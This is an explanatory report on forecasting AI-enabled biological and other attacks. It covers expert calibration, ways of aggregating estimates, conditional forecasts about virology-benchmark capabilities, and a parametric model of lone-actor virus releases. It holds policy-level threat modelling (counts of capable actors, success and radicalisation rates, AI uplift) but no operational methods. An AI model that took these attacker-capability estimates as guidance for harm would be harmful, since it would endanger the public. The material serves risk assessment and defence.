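| Records of terrorism | The number of recorded attacks next year that use a chemical | Attacks far larger than those on record |

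Benchmarks are the easiest to use because companies release new models so often. Murray and colleagues used a benchmark differently in their cyberattack pilot. They asked experts to assume that a given hacking task was the hardest a model could solve, then estimate an attacker's chance of success. The experts were using the benchmark as evidence, and the exercise didn't show which of them interpreted it well. The organisers could have tested this by also asking the experts to predict the scores of models that nobody had yet evaluated.

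Laboratory trials are closest to the question that AI companies care about, but there are few of them. The answers to ten questions about one trial would not be independent. If the participants were unusually skilled, an expert who did not anticipate this could miss all ten, and the calibration formula would count ten separate errors. The same could happen with ten benchmark questions if AI improved faster than anyone expected. It is safer to take two or three questions from each source. The studies Colson and Cooke reviewed used between 7 and 17 seeds, and the weights were unstable with only a few seeds.

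On a mixed panel, a terrorism researcher may do badly on questions about AI benchmarks and so lose influence over the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which is the subject she knows best. Cooke describes a version of the model that partly solves this by calculating a separate information score for each question, so that experts can reduce their own weight on subjects they know less about by giving wider ranges. But the calibration score still covers all the seeds together. For a panel that draws on five kinds of knowledge, a separate set of seeds for each part of the problem may work better, even though it means writing many more questions.

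Experts also shouldn't be able to look up the answers to the seed questions. Panels that follow the IDEA protocol encourage members to consult outside sources, and a chatbot can find most published statistics in seconds. Questions about figures that will be published a few weeks after the elicitation avoid this problem.

Organisers who don't want to calculate weights can still use seed questions, whose answers are already known, to see which experts do well. One survey, for example, ranked its respondents on 12 such questions.

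### Does skill on seeds carry over to rare attacks?

Skill would first have to persist from one seed question to the next. Cooke and colleagues tested this by creating scrambled panels. For each question, they randomly assigned the real experts' answers to an equal number of imaginary experts. If some experts had done better only through luck, the real panels should have looked much like the scrambled ones.

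Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled versions of each of the 49 panels. In 20 of the studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would have produced about two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that differences between experts might be pure noise in about a fifth of panels. In the rest, some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on one set of questions on one occasion.

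An individual expert's weight can still depend heavily on which seeds the organisers choose. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 seeds. Only eight of the 20 experts received weight with any set. For seven of those eight, the weight was zero with some sets and 100% with others. The researchers say that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights. They also warn that if differences in performance came from conditions specific to the seeds, the results might not extend to the questions a panel was set up to answer.

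For forecasts of rare attacks, experts' skill would also have to carry over from familiar quantities to human intentions, and from common events to very unlikely ones. No published study seems to have tested whether it does, and it cannot be tested directly while there are no attacks to score forecasts against.

As an indirect test, organisers could set weights using the benchmark and outbreak questions and see whether those weights improve forecasts of terrorism statistics. They could also include seeds with very small answers, such as the share of laboratory workers who report an infection caught at work. If the same experts did well on all of these, it would be more reasonable to trust them on attacks. One panel would not be enough, because with ten experts the rank correlation between their scores on two subjects has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. Several panels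 would have to use comparable seeds and pool the results.

Until someone does this, equal weights seem the better choice for the main estimate of a rare attack. Organisers should still use seeds, because they reveal overconfidence and show the panel how often its ranges miss. Organisers can also publish the weighted result next to the unweighted one. The choice matters only if the two are far apart, in which case readers should know which experts' answers cause the difference and how those experts did on each kind of seed.

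### Five estimates and three answers

Equal weighting still leaves a choice between averages. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The table shows three ways to combine their answers, and what happens if one expert at either end becomes more extreme:

| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest falls to 0.00005% | Highest rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
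| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.24% | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.28% | 1.28% | 4.28% |

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts is correct and nobody knows which. A government that gives each expert a one-in-five chance of being correct should act as though the risk is 1.28%, because the most worried expert might be right. But that expert's estimate makes up 78% of the total, so if that expert misread the question, the result is nearly four times too high. The Classical Model also uses an arithmetic mean, but with unequal weights.

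The geometric mean fits a different situation, in which every expert is trying to measure the same thing and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It is very sensitive to tiny numbers, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, combined its members' estimates this way for events that could kill more than a million people in a single year of the next decade. For an alien invasion, three members gave 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%, and the combined figure was 0.00014%, almost 250 times lower than the arithmetic mean.

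Samotsvety takes the geometric mean of experts' odds rather than of their probabilities, which makes almost no difference for rare events but matters for more likely ones. If two experts give an event 1% and 99%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10%. The geometric mean for the event not happening is also about 10%, but the two should add up to 100%. Using the odds gives 50% for both. Also, if new evidence makes every expert triple their odds, the combined odds triple too.

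Using the median means trusting the order of the estimates more than their exact size. It protects best against typing errors and misunderstood questions, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. If the two highest estimates both rose to 50%, the median would still be 0.3%.

When experts give ranges instead of single probabilities, analysts often average the lower limits and average the upper limits. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. The analyst should average the full distributions, which in this case keeps most of the probability within the two original ranges. Colson and Cooke report that a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the averaged limits as miscalibrated in 18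 of the 33 studies.

Averaging the experts' full distributions, rather than just their medians, also improves the best estimate. On the CDC's salmonella question, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically produced an error about 1.5 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted combination, and that the performance-weighted combination did better still.

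For rare attacks, the arithmetic mean is a sensible main estimate if the organisers have checked the highest answers with the experts who gave them, because a decision-maker who can't tell which experts are right should take the high estimates seriously. The median should be reported with the mean as a check. In this example, it shows that most of the panel thinks the risk is far below 1.28%.

### When to push the estimate away from the middle

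Averaging can leave a panel's estimate too close to the base rate. Suppose two experts both start from a base rate of 0.1%. Each then learns a different fact that triples the odds, so each estimates 0.3%. Any average of their estimates is 0.3%, but someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by nine and estimate about 0.9%.

Extremising is meant to correct for this by making the combined forecast more extreme. The usual method raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1, which moves probabilities above 50% towards 100% and those below 50% towards zero. With a power of 1.5, the two experts' 0.3% falls to less than 0.02%. This is the wrong direction, because both experts had learned something that made an attack more likely.

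For rare events, organisers should therefore measure from the base rate instead of from 50%. If *b* is the base-rate odds and *o* is the combined odds, the adjusted odds are

*b* × (*o*/*b*)^*a*,

where *a* is the power. In the two-expert example, the correct value of *a* is 2. For the five estimates above, with a geometric mean of 0.24% and an assumed base rate of 0.1%, a power of 1.5 gives about 0.37%. The usual method would give 0.012%, about thirty times lower.

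Extremising is justified if the experts have different evidence and the organisers have enough resolved questions to estimate the power *a*. A panel on rare attacks seldom meets either condition. Its members have usually read the same evidence pack and heard each other's arguments, and there are no past attacks of the right kind to estimate *a* from. The experts may not even agree on the base rate. It is better to leave extremising out of the main estimate.

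### Disagreement that no average should hide

Samotsvety's combined probability that biological weapons would kill more than a million people in one of those ten years was 2.2%, from individual estimates of 2%, 2% and 2.5%. Its combined figure for AI was about 10%, from six estimates ranging from 1% to 40%. Samotsvety prints all the individual estimates, so readers can see that the forecasters disagreed far more about AI, which the combined figures don't show. Readers can also see that only three people answered the question on biological weapons, which makes their agreement less impressive.

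Panels on AI-enabled attacks should publish each expert's estimates anonymously, as Murray and colleagues did for their cyberattack pilot, where opinions also differed widely. If a panel is so small that readers could guess who gave which answer, the organisers can publish counts instead. For the five invented experts, they could write that two put the yearly chance at 1% or more, two put it at 0.1% or less, and the highest estimate was a thousand times the lowest.

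Analysts should keep each expert's uncertainty separate from the disagreement between experts. If five experts each put the chance of an event between 0.01% and 1%, they are all unsure, and a good laboratory trial might help all of them. If instead two are confident the chance is below 0.01% and three are confident it is above 1%, they probably have different beliefs about how the world works. Both panels could produce the same average and nearly the same overall range.

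When experts are confidently split, two estimates are needed, each with the assumption behind it. For example, the experts might agree on how often an attempted attack would succeed but disagree on whether a decade will see one attempt or fifty attempts. The organisers could publish one probability for each number of attempts. An intelligence agency may know which number is closer to the truth, even if it can't tell the panel.

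## Asking how the risk changes if AI reaches a given capability

An AI company cannot work out from a panel's combined estimates how much a more capable model would add to the risk, however carefully an analyst combines them. Organisers can get closer with a conditional forecast, in which they ask each expert for the probability of an event and then for its probability if AI reaches a given capability. However, the difference between the two answers is usually not the effect of the capability.

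### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The best-known study of this kind is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which FRI published in July 2025. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then described thirteen possible AI capabilities and asked how each would change that probability. For the main capability results, they asked the panel to assume that AI had reached the capability in the first quarter of 2026.

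Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest had expertise in one of the two. Some worked in leading molecular biology laboratories, while others came from think tanks or from workshops on AI and biosecurity. This mix makes it somewhat less likely that the panel included only people who already worried about AI. But the breakdown has no category for people who study AI.

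These were the experts' median answers:

| What the experts assumed | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Its main chart gives a 95% confidence interval for each median but does not show how widely the experts disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives a rough idea of the disagreement by reporting a later FRI survey about almost the same event. The median was again 0.3%, but about a quarter of the 77 forecasters answered 0.005% or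 less and about a quarter answered 1% or more. That survey counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused. If the 2025 panel understood the term the same way, part of its 0.3% reflects the risk of accidents rather than terrorism.

Righetti, a co-author of the 2025 study, found a similar rise, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, in his own model of attacks by lone individuals. Because he worked on both, the two results support each other less than independent results would.

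The median risk in the table was slightly lower for a world in which half of all non-experts can synthesise influenza than for one in which AI does well on a written test, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, since a median of 46 answers isn't very precise. Or the experts may have taken the test result as a sign of how powerful AI would be in general.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

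The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) checks whether someone can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment and what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test leaves out general laboratory methods and some material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

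Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions from their own specialities. One reason is that an answer in the multiple-response format must include every correct option to score. The answer key also records what virologists would agree on, and SecureBio suggests that individual virologists are often poor at guessing what their colleagues think. Language models may do better because they have learned from the writing of many specialists.

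A high score therefore shows that a model can give the advice a few specialists would probably agree on. Such advice could be very useful to someone whose experiment has failed. But SecureBio points out that the test does not measure hazard as such, and that laboratories use all the techniques it covers every day for beneficial research.

The test also doesn't show how well people can use a model's advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that biology novices with access to language models scored 28%, while the latest models score 55–61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, but some probably asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise a good answer. Even so, they scored slightly above the virologists' average. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that language models can enable people with limited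 biology training to perform at or above expert level.

### A result that came years early

Williams and colleagues also asked when AI would reach these capabilities. Most experts expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME's *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team. FRI thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability by then, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

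Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, works at SecureBio and was testing AI systems on the VCT around that time. TIME reports that the forecasters didn't know this. The timing question therefore worked much like a seed question, and most of the panel missed by at least five years.

AI had moved ahead of individual virologists, the easier comparison, before the survey began. SecureBio later found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, did better than the median virologist. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

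Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio says only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on a revised version that makes shortcuts harder. SecureBio switched off one layer of safeguards and excluded any questions the model refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than how much help an ordinary user would get.

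Models from developers other than OpenAI and Google also score highly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 52% for both Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 107 text-only questions from the revised test, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

Sources seem to differ on exactly when AI matched the top team. Hindustan Times describes scores of 55–61% as on a par with teams of top virologists, which is hard to reconcile with FRI's finding that o3 had already matched the best team. The two comparisons may use different sets of questions. But even if AI reached that level only in 2026, it did so years before most of the panel expected.

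This mistake casts doubt on both of the experts' main estimates, though it does not show that they were wrong about biology or terrorism. Most of the experts who gave the 0.3% estimate thought this capability would not exist in 2028, so by their own reasoning the estimate was probably too low. The 1.5% estimate may have been too high because of what the experts had to imagine to give it.

### Why 1.5% is not a measured effect

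TIME suggested that one year of AI progress might have made a human-caused pandemic five times as likely. The argument is that experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test, and AI has passed it, so the risk must now be 1.5%.

But an expert who assumes that AI has passed the test must also consider what else would be true in that world. Murray and colleagues explicitly ask experts who learn of one capability to consider what broader capabilities it implies. An expert who had expected AI to match top virologists in 2032 would infer from a pass in early 2026 that AI was about six years ahead of her forecast. She might then also expect it to be better at planning, operating laboratory equipment and much else, and her 1.5% estimate includes the danger from all of these.

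The news alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of fast AI progress, in which case the risk is 2.1%, and a 90% chance of slow progress, in which case it is 0.1%. Her overall estimate is

0.1 × 2.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.3%.

Suppose also that AI has a 70% chance of passing the test if progress is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow. It then passes in 7% of possible futures because progress is fast and in 2.7% although progress is slow, or 9.7% in all. If it passes, the chance that progress is fast is 7/9.7, or about 72%, and her estimate of the risk becomes

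0.72 × 2.1% + 0.28 × 0.1% ≈ 1.5%.

In this invented example, skill at virology questions has no effect on the risk, so training a model to fail the test would not make anyone safer. The test result only indicates which kind of world the expert is in, as a falling barometer indicates a coming storm without causing it.

Once AI reached the capability, people could see what else had changed instead of imagining it. Some of these changes were less alarming than the experts may have expected. For example, in Active Site's laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage on the most demanding measure. In the later FRI survey, the median forecast was still 0.3% even though AI had already matched the virologists. That survey may have used a different panel, so its result doesn't show that the first panel's members failed to update their forecasts. TIME reports that FRI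 planned to ask the same experts again, which would be a much better test.

A conditional forecast can also make the effect of a capability look too small. Hindustan Times reports that results on the VCT influenced AI companies' decisions to add safety measures. An expert who expects this reaction will give a lower conditional risk than one who imagines the same model without new safeguards. The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of the capability itself.

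### What the safeguards might change

In another set of questions, the experts assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and considered two groups of safeguards. The first required leading AI models to have closed weights, meaning outsiders can't download them, and protections against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Under the second, major economies legally required companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

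With both groups in place, the risk returned close to 0.3% in either scenario. In the 50% scenario, it fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing almost nine-tenths of the increase. This is encouraging but depends on conditions that are hard to meet. FRI's headline finding mentions screening and protections against jailbreaks but leaves out closed weights. Some developers of capable models, including DeepSeek, usually publish their weights. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that screening was still partly voluntary when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US Congress to require it.

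Governments that require screening are probably also taking other steps against biological attacks, such as watching for unusual outbreaks. Some of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may reflect forecasters' expectation of those steps, so a government that introduced only the listed safeguards might reduce the risk by less.

The 50% is also ambiguous. It could mean that half of non-experts can already synthesise influenza because AI has taught them, in which case a safeguard that stops AI from helping would come too late to stop those people. Or it could be the success rate in a trial with the safeguards switched off, in which case the same safeguard could prevent nearly all of the harm. Two experts who agree about the risk could therefore give very different answers because they read the question differently.

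### A coherence test for one forecaster

Organisers can check whether one expert's answers fit together. Let *E* be the epidemic and *A* be the event that AI reaches the capability by the stated date, and let P(*E* | *A*) be the probability of *E* if *A* is true. The expert's answers must satisfy

P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* | *A*) + (1 − P(*A*)) × P(*E* | not *A*).

Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 0.3%, the risk if AI reaches the capability at 1.5%, and the chance that AI reaches it at 10%. Futures in which AI reaches the capability then contribute 10% of 1.5%, or 0.15%, which is half of her total. The other 0.15% has to come from the 90% of futures in which AI doesn't reach it, so her estimate for those futures is 0.15%/0.9, or about 0.17%. She therefore thinks the risk is nine times as high with the capability as without it. Comparing 1.5% with 0.3% gives only a factor of five because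 the 0.3% already includes some chance that AI reaches the capability.

The same calculation for other probabilities of the capability gives these results:

| Chance that AI reaches the capability | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 15% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | Impossible (−0.21%) |

If she gives the capability more than a 20% chance, she contradicts her other two answers. Even 20% isn't believable, because it would mean that a laboratory accident or an attack without this capability could never cause such an epidemic. If she thinks the risk without the capability is at least 0.2%, she can't give the capability more than about an 8% chance.

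Most of the FRI panel expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, so many of them probably thought it unlikely by early 2026. That is consistent with the panel's estimates of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reaches the capability. But once an expert learns that AI has reached it, P(*A*) becomes 100% and her two estimates have to be equal. The formula doesn't show whether she should raise the 0.3%, lower the 1.5% or do both.

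The test is stricter when there are several capabilities, and FRI found that some of the others raised the median risk by a similar amount. An expert might give each of three capabilities a 10% chance and put the risk at 1.5% if any of them occurs. If no two occurred together, the three would contribute 0.45% to the overall risk. That is more than her overall estimate of 0.3%, so she must expect them to overlap. This would make sense if she treats each one as a sign of the same general progress in AI.

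The test works only if the expert's first answer allows for the possibility that AI reaches the capability. FRI labels the 0.3% "unconditionally" in one chart, which suggests that the figure includes this possibility, but elsewhere calls it the baseline risk. An expert could reasonably take "baseline" to mean a world in which AI stays as it is. She could then give a baseline risk of 0.3%, a risk of 1.5% if AI reaches the capability, and a 50% chance that it does, without contradicting herself. Organisers should therefore state whether the first answer should include the possibility that AI reaches the capability.

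### Why the group's medians can fail

The median for each question may come from a different person, so a panel's medians can contradict each other even if every member's answers are coherent. Here are three invented experts:

| | Chance of the capability | Overall risk | Risk with the capability | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.16% |
| Expert 2 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
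| Expert 3 | 40% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.67% |
| Median of the given answers | 30% | 0.3% | 1.5% | Impossible |

All three members' answers pass the test. But the medians imply that the capability contributes a risk of 0.45% (30% of 1.5%), which is more than the median total risk of 0.3%. Someone who tested only the medians would wrongly conclude that the panel had made a mistake. The medians can also be consistent when some members' own answers are not.

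Medians can also exaggerate how much the typical expert's estimate changes. The median risk in this example rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, a factor of five, as in FRI's study. But the experts' own estimates rise by factors of 10, 2 and 1.5, so the median factor is 2. FRI's fivefold increase is also a ratio of two medians, so the median of its experts' own increases may be different. Publishing each expert's answers together would show how much each expert's estimate rose.

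Analysts who want a coherent result for the whole panel can average the experts' probabilities that both events happen, then divide by their average probability of the capability. Multiplying each expert's chance of the capability by their risk with it gives 0.15%, 0.06% and 0.6%, or 0.27% on average. The average chance of the capability is 25%, so the panel's conditional risk is 0.27/25, or about 1.1%. Averaging the three conditional forecasts directly would give about 1.6%. The first method gives less weight to Expert 1, who forecast the highest risk if AI reaches the capability but thought that very unlikely.

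### Asking about a decision

Conditional forecasts are more useful to a company when the condition is something the company can choose. Organisers might ask experts to suppose that a company has a model that matches the top virology team. The experts would then estimate the risk if the company releases the model to the public, and the risk if it limits access to vetted researchers. Both estimates assume the same level of AI progress, so the difference between them is closer to the effect of the release.

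The experts would still have to make assumptions about what rival companies will do. If a rival is about to release a similar model, withholding this one may change the risk very little, and an expert who assumes no such release will estimate a larger difference. The question writers should therefore specify which other models are available. They should also state that the company's decision isn't a response to secret evidence of danger, because otherwise the experts could treat the decision as evidence about the risk.

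The original type of question may be better for a government preparing its hospitals, because the government needs to know how much risk to expect if AI continues to improve, whatever the cause. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios suit this purpose because they describe AI progress as a whole. VCT scores can then serve as an early warning, as long as officials check whether the other changes the experts had in mind are happening too.

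## Building an estimate from its parts

An expert might raise her forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% for a world with more capable AI because she expects more people to attempt an attack, more of them to succeed, or epidemics to be deadlier. A conditional forecast doesn't show which of these reasons she had, but a risk model can, because experts estimate each part separately.

Splitting a risk into parameters lets organisers give each one to the panel members who know most about it. It also shows which parameter causes a disagreement about the total.

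Splitting has drawbacks too. Murray and colleagues, who published SaferAI's method for building risk models in December 2025, point out that an expert who judges a broad step can draw on a general sense of how often it succeeds, by whatever route. Once modellers name particular routes, they will miss some. Experts may also picture different attackers when they estimate different parts, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

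### Six parameters for one kind of attack

Righetti wrote his report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern advanced AI. He models one narrow danger, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting for no state or terrorist organisation, releases an infectious virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

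| Parameter | What it measures | Main sources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, actors | People with a given level of education and enough money | US statistics on degrees and wealth, extrapolated to the world | High |
| *L*, laboratory success | Share of them who could reconstruct a known virus in a working laboratory | Earlier estimates, a survey, error rates in other skilled work | Low |
| *O*, operational success | Share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | Records of terrorist plots and other serious crimes, a survey | Medium |
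| *R*, radicalisation | Share of those who would try in a given year | Past cases, rates of other rare violence, a survey | Low |
| *E*, escalation | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Private conversations with experts, published research | Low |
| *D*, damage | Deaths if it does | Death tolls of natural epidemics | High |

The last column gives Righetti's own rating of the available evidence. The survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, which is another reason not to treat that study's forecasts and his as independent.

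Righetti defines *O* in the body of his report as the share who succeed, but his summary table labels it the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The body's definition fits the numbers better, since they are higher for people with doctorates. Righetti also gives different values for the other groups in different places (26%, 33% and 50%). The calculation below uses the body's definition and the values from the body's table for *O*.

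| Group | *A* | *L* | *O* | People who could do it | *R*, per million a year | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 | 0.3 | 0.0059 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The estimates for the three groups add up to about 0.0077 attacks a year. Righetti puts *E* at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%, which matches his baseline estimate. His 90% credible interval is 0.02% to 1.4%. People with doctorates make up a fifth of those who could do it but account for about three-quarters of the risk.

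A reader who took the summary table's label literally would get almost the same total, because the errors cancel, but would attribute less than two-fifths of the risk to people with doctorates. A government that relied on that breakdown might watch the wrong group.

### How the sources became numbers

Righetti's sources for *L* give widely different values. For people with doctorates, an earlier assessment by 12 experts put the success rate at 55–75%, the survey implied about 11%, and error rates from fields such as surgery suggested about 13%. He chose 20%, with a range from 5% to 50%.

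Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those willing to spend a month would spend a year. Based on the survey's median answers, 63% of successes among science graduates would come from people who persist for at least a year. To raise the group's success rate by much, AI would therefore have to help people who now give up after three to six months.

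The estimates of *R* differ even more. The historical record contains about two comparable cases in 30 years, which suggests roughly 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Survey answers for the same group ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti thought some of these were unreasonably high, suspected that respondents had misread the question, and gave more weight to the historical record. That seems sensible, but secret or abandoned plots don't appear in that record, and a tenfold change in *R* for every group changes the final estimate tenfold.

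For *E*, he multiplies probabilities of 40%, 50% and 80% to get 16%, which he rounds to about 20%. Readers have to trust him on these inputs, since he relies heavily on private conversations and leaves out some of his reasons because they could help an attacker.

### What the assumed AI capabilities change

Righetti then assumes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can reconstruct a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel appointed by the US national security community rates as satisfactory. He also assumes no new safeguards.

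The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%). The number of people who could carry out an attack rises about tenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less likely to try. People with doctorates now account for only about a fifth of the risk.

The trial result alone would produce only part of this increase. Righetti also doubles the success rate of people with doctorates, raises that of people without science degrees to 1%, and doubles the share of both less educated groups who would try, because people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to work. The formula above gives about 0.47% if only the graduates' success rate changes and 1.1% with all the changes, so about two-thirds of the increase comes from judgements that the trial would not test.

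These judgements matter because the parameters are multiplied together. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their radicalisation rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

He also considers AI that helps identify more dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the epidemics are deadlier.

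### Why medians do not multiply

Righetti's baseline probability is 0.15%, and he expects an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people. Multiplying the two gives 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports about 2,000.

The median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. For example, if two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10, both medians are 2, and multiplying them gives 4. But the nine equally likely products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 100, and their median is 10. For independent quantities, the average of the product does equal the product of the averages. Each average here is about 4.3, and the average product is about 19.

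In Righetti's model, the 0.15% is a median, while the 2.5 million appears to be an average. His range for deaths is 0.1 million to 10 million. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1 million and the average is about 2.7 million. The 3,750 is therefore the product of a median and an average, and is itself neither a median nor an average. Using the median of 1 million deaths instead gives 1,500, which is closer to his figure.

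His count of capable people can cause the same confusion. His figures for the three groups, 22,000, 100,000 and 49,000, add up to 171,000, almost twice his total of 89,000. The group figures appear to be averages, while the total is a median.

The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is also the median of a wide range, from 146 to 35,000. Under the same assumption about the shape of the distribution, the average is about 8,000. A government comparing a safeguard's cost with the lives it would save needs the average, because using the median would undervalue the safeguard by a factor of four.

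Righetti uses a Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying single values. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from the range the analyst considers plausible, with likelier values drawn more often. It puts those values into the formula and records the answer, and it does this 100,000 times. The analyst then sorts the answers. The middle one is the median, and the 90% interval runs from the 5,000th to the 95,000th.

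The simulation also gives a more realistic range than multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones. For science graduates, the low values of *A*, *L* and *O* multiply to 1,000 capable people and the high values to 1.1 million. The simulated range is narrower, from 4,000 to 310,000, because all three values are very unlikely to be low or high at once if they vary independently.

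### What the reviewers changed

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. The reviewers gave a low and a high estimate for every parameter, saw the total their estimates implied, and could give a different total if they didn't believe it. Afterwards they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own.

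The six experts' median probability of an epidemic was 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% with the assumed AI capabilities, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. The parts of the estimate show that they largely accepted his view of the present but expected AI to help less. They started from a similar number of capable people, 75,000 to his 89,000, but expected AI to raise it to 350,000 rather than 981,000.

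The medians don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. On some parameters, two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. The typical range also widened at later steps of the model, from about tenfold for the number of actors to a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for deaths.

Several reviewers changed the total that their own parameters implied, but overall the implied totals were close to the reviewers' final answers. The agreement is weak evidence that the formula works, because the reviewers had just seen its result. Organisers could test the formula better by asking half the reviewers for a total before showing it to them.

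### From a benchmark score to a parameter

Righetti decided for himself how a trial result would change each parameter. In SaferAI's method, a panel makes that judgement. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.
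3. Estimate these parameters for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose an indicator for each parameter, usually a benchmark whose tasks range from easy to hard.
5. Use the IDEA protocol to ask experts what the parameter would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve.
6. Combine the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation.

Experts give estimates for the fifth step on about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and analysts fill in the values between them. When a company tests a new model, analysts can use its benchmark score to look up the parameter without reconvening the panel. But building the risk model for one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has also tried simulated experts.

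In the final step, the computer picks one expert at random and uses that person's estimates for every parameter, then picks again for the next run. This keeps each expert's estimates together. If one expert expects ten attempts a year with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects one attempt with a 10% chance, both expect 0.1 successful attacks a year. Averaging each parameter first gives 5.5 attempts with a 5.5% chance each, or about 0.3 successful attacks, three times what either expert expects.

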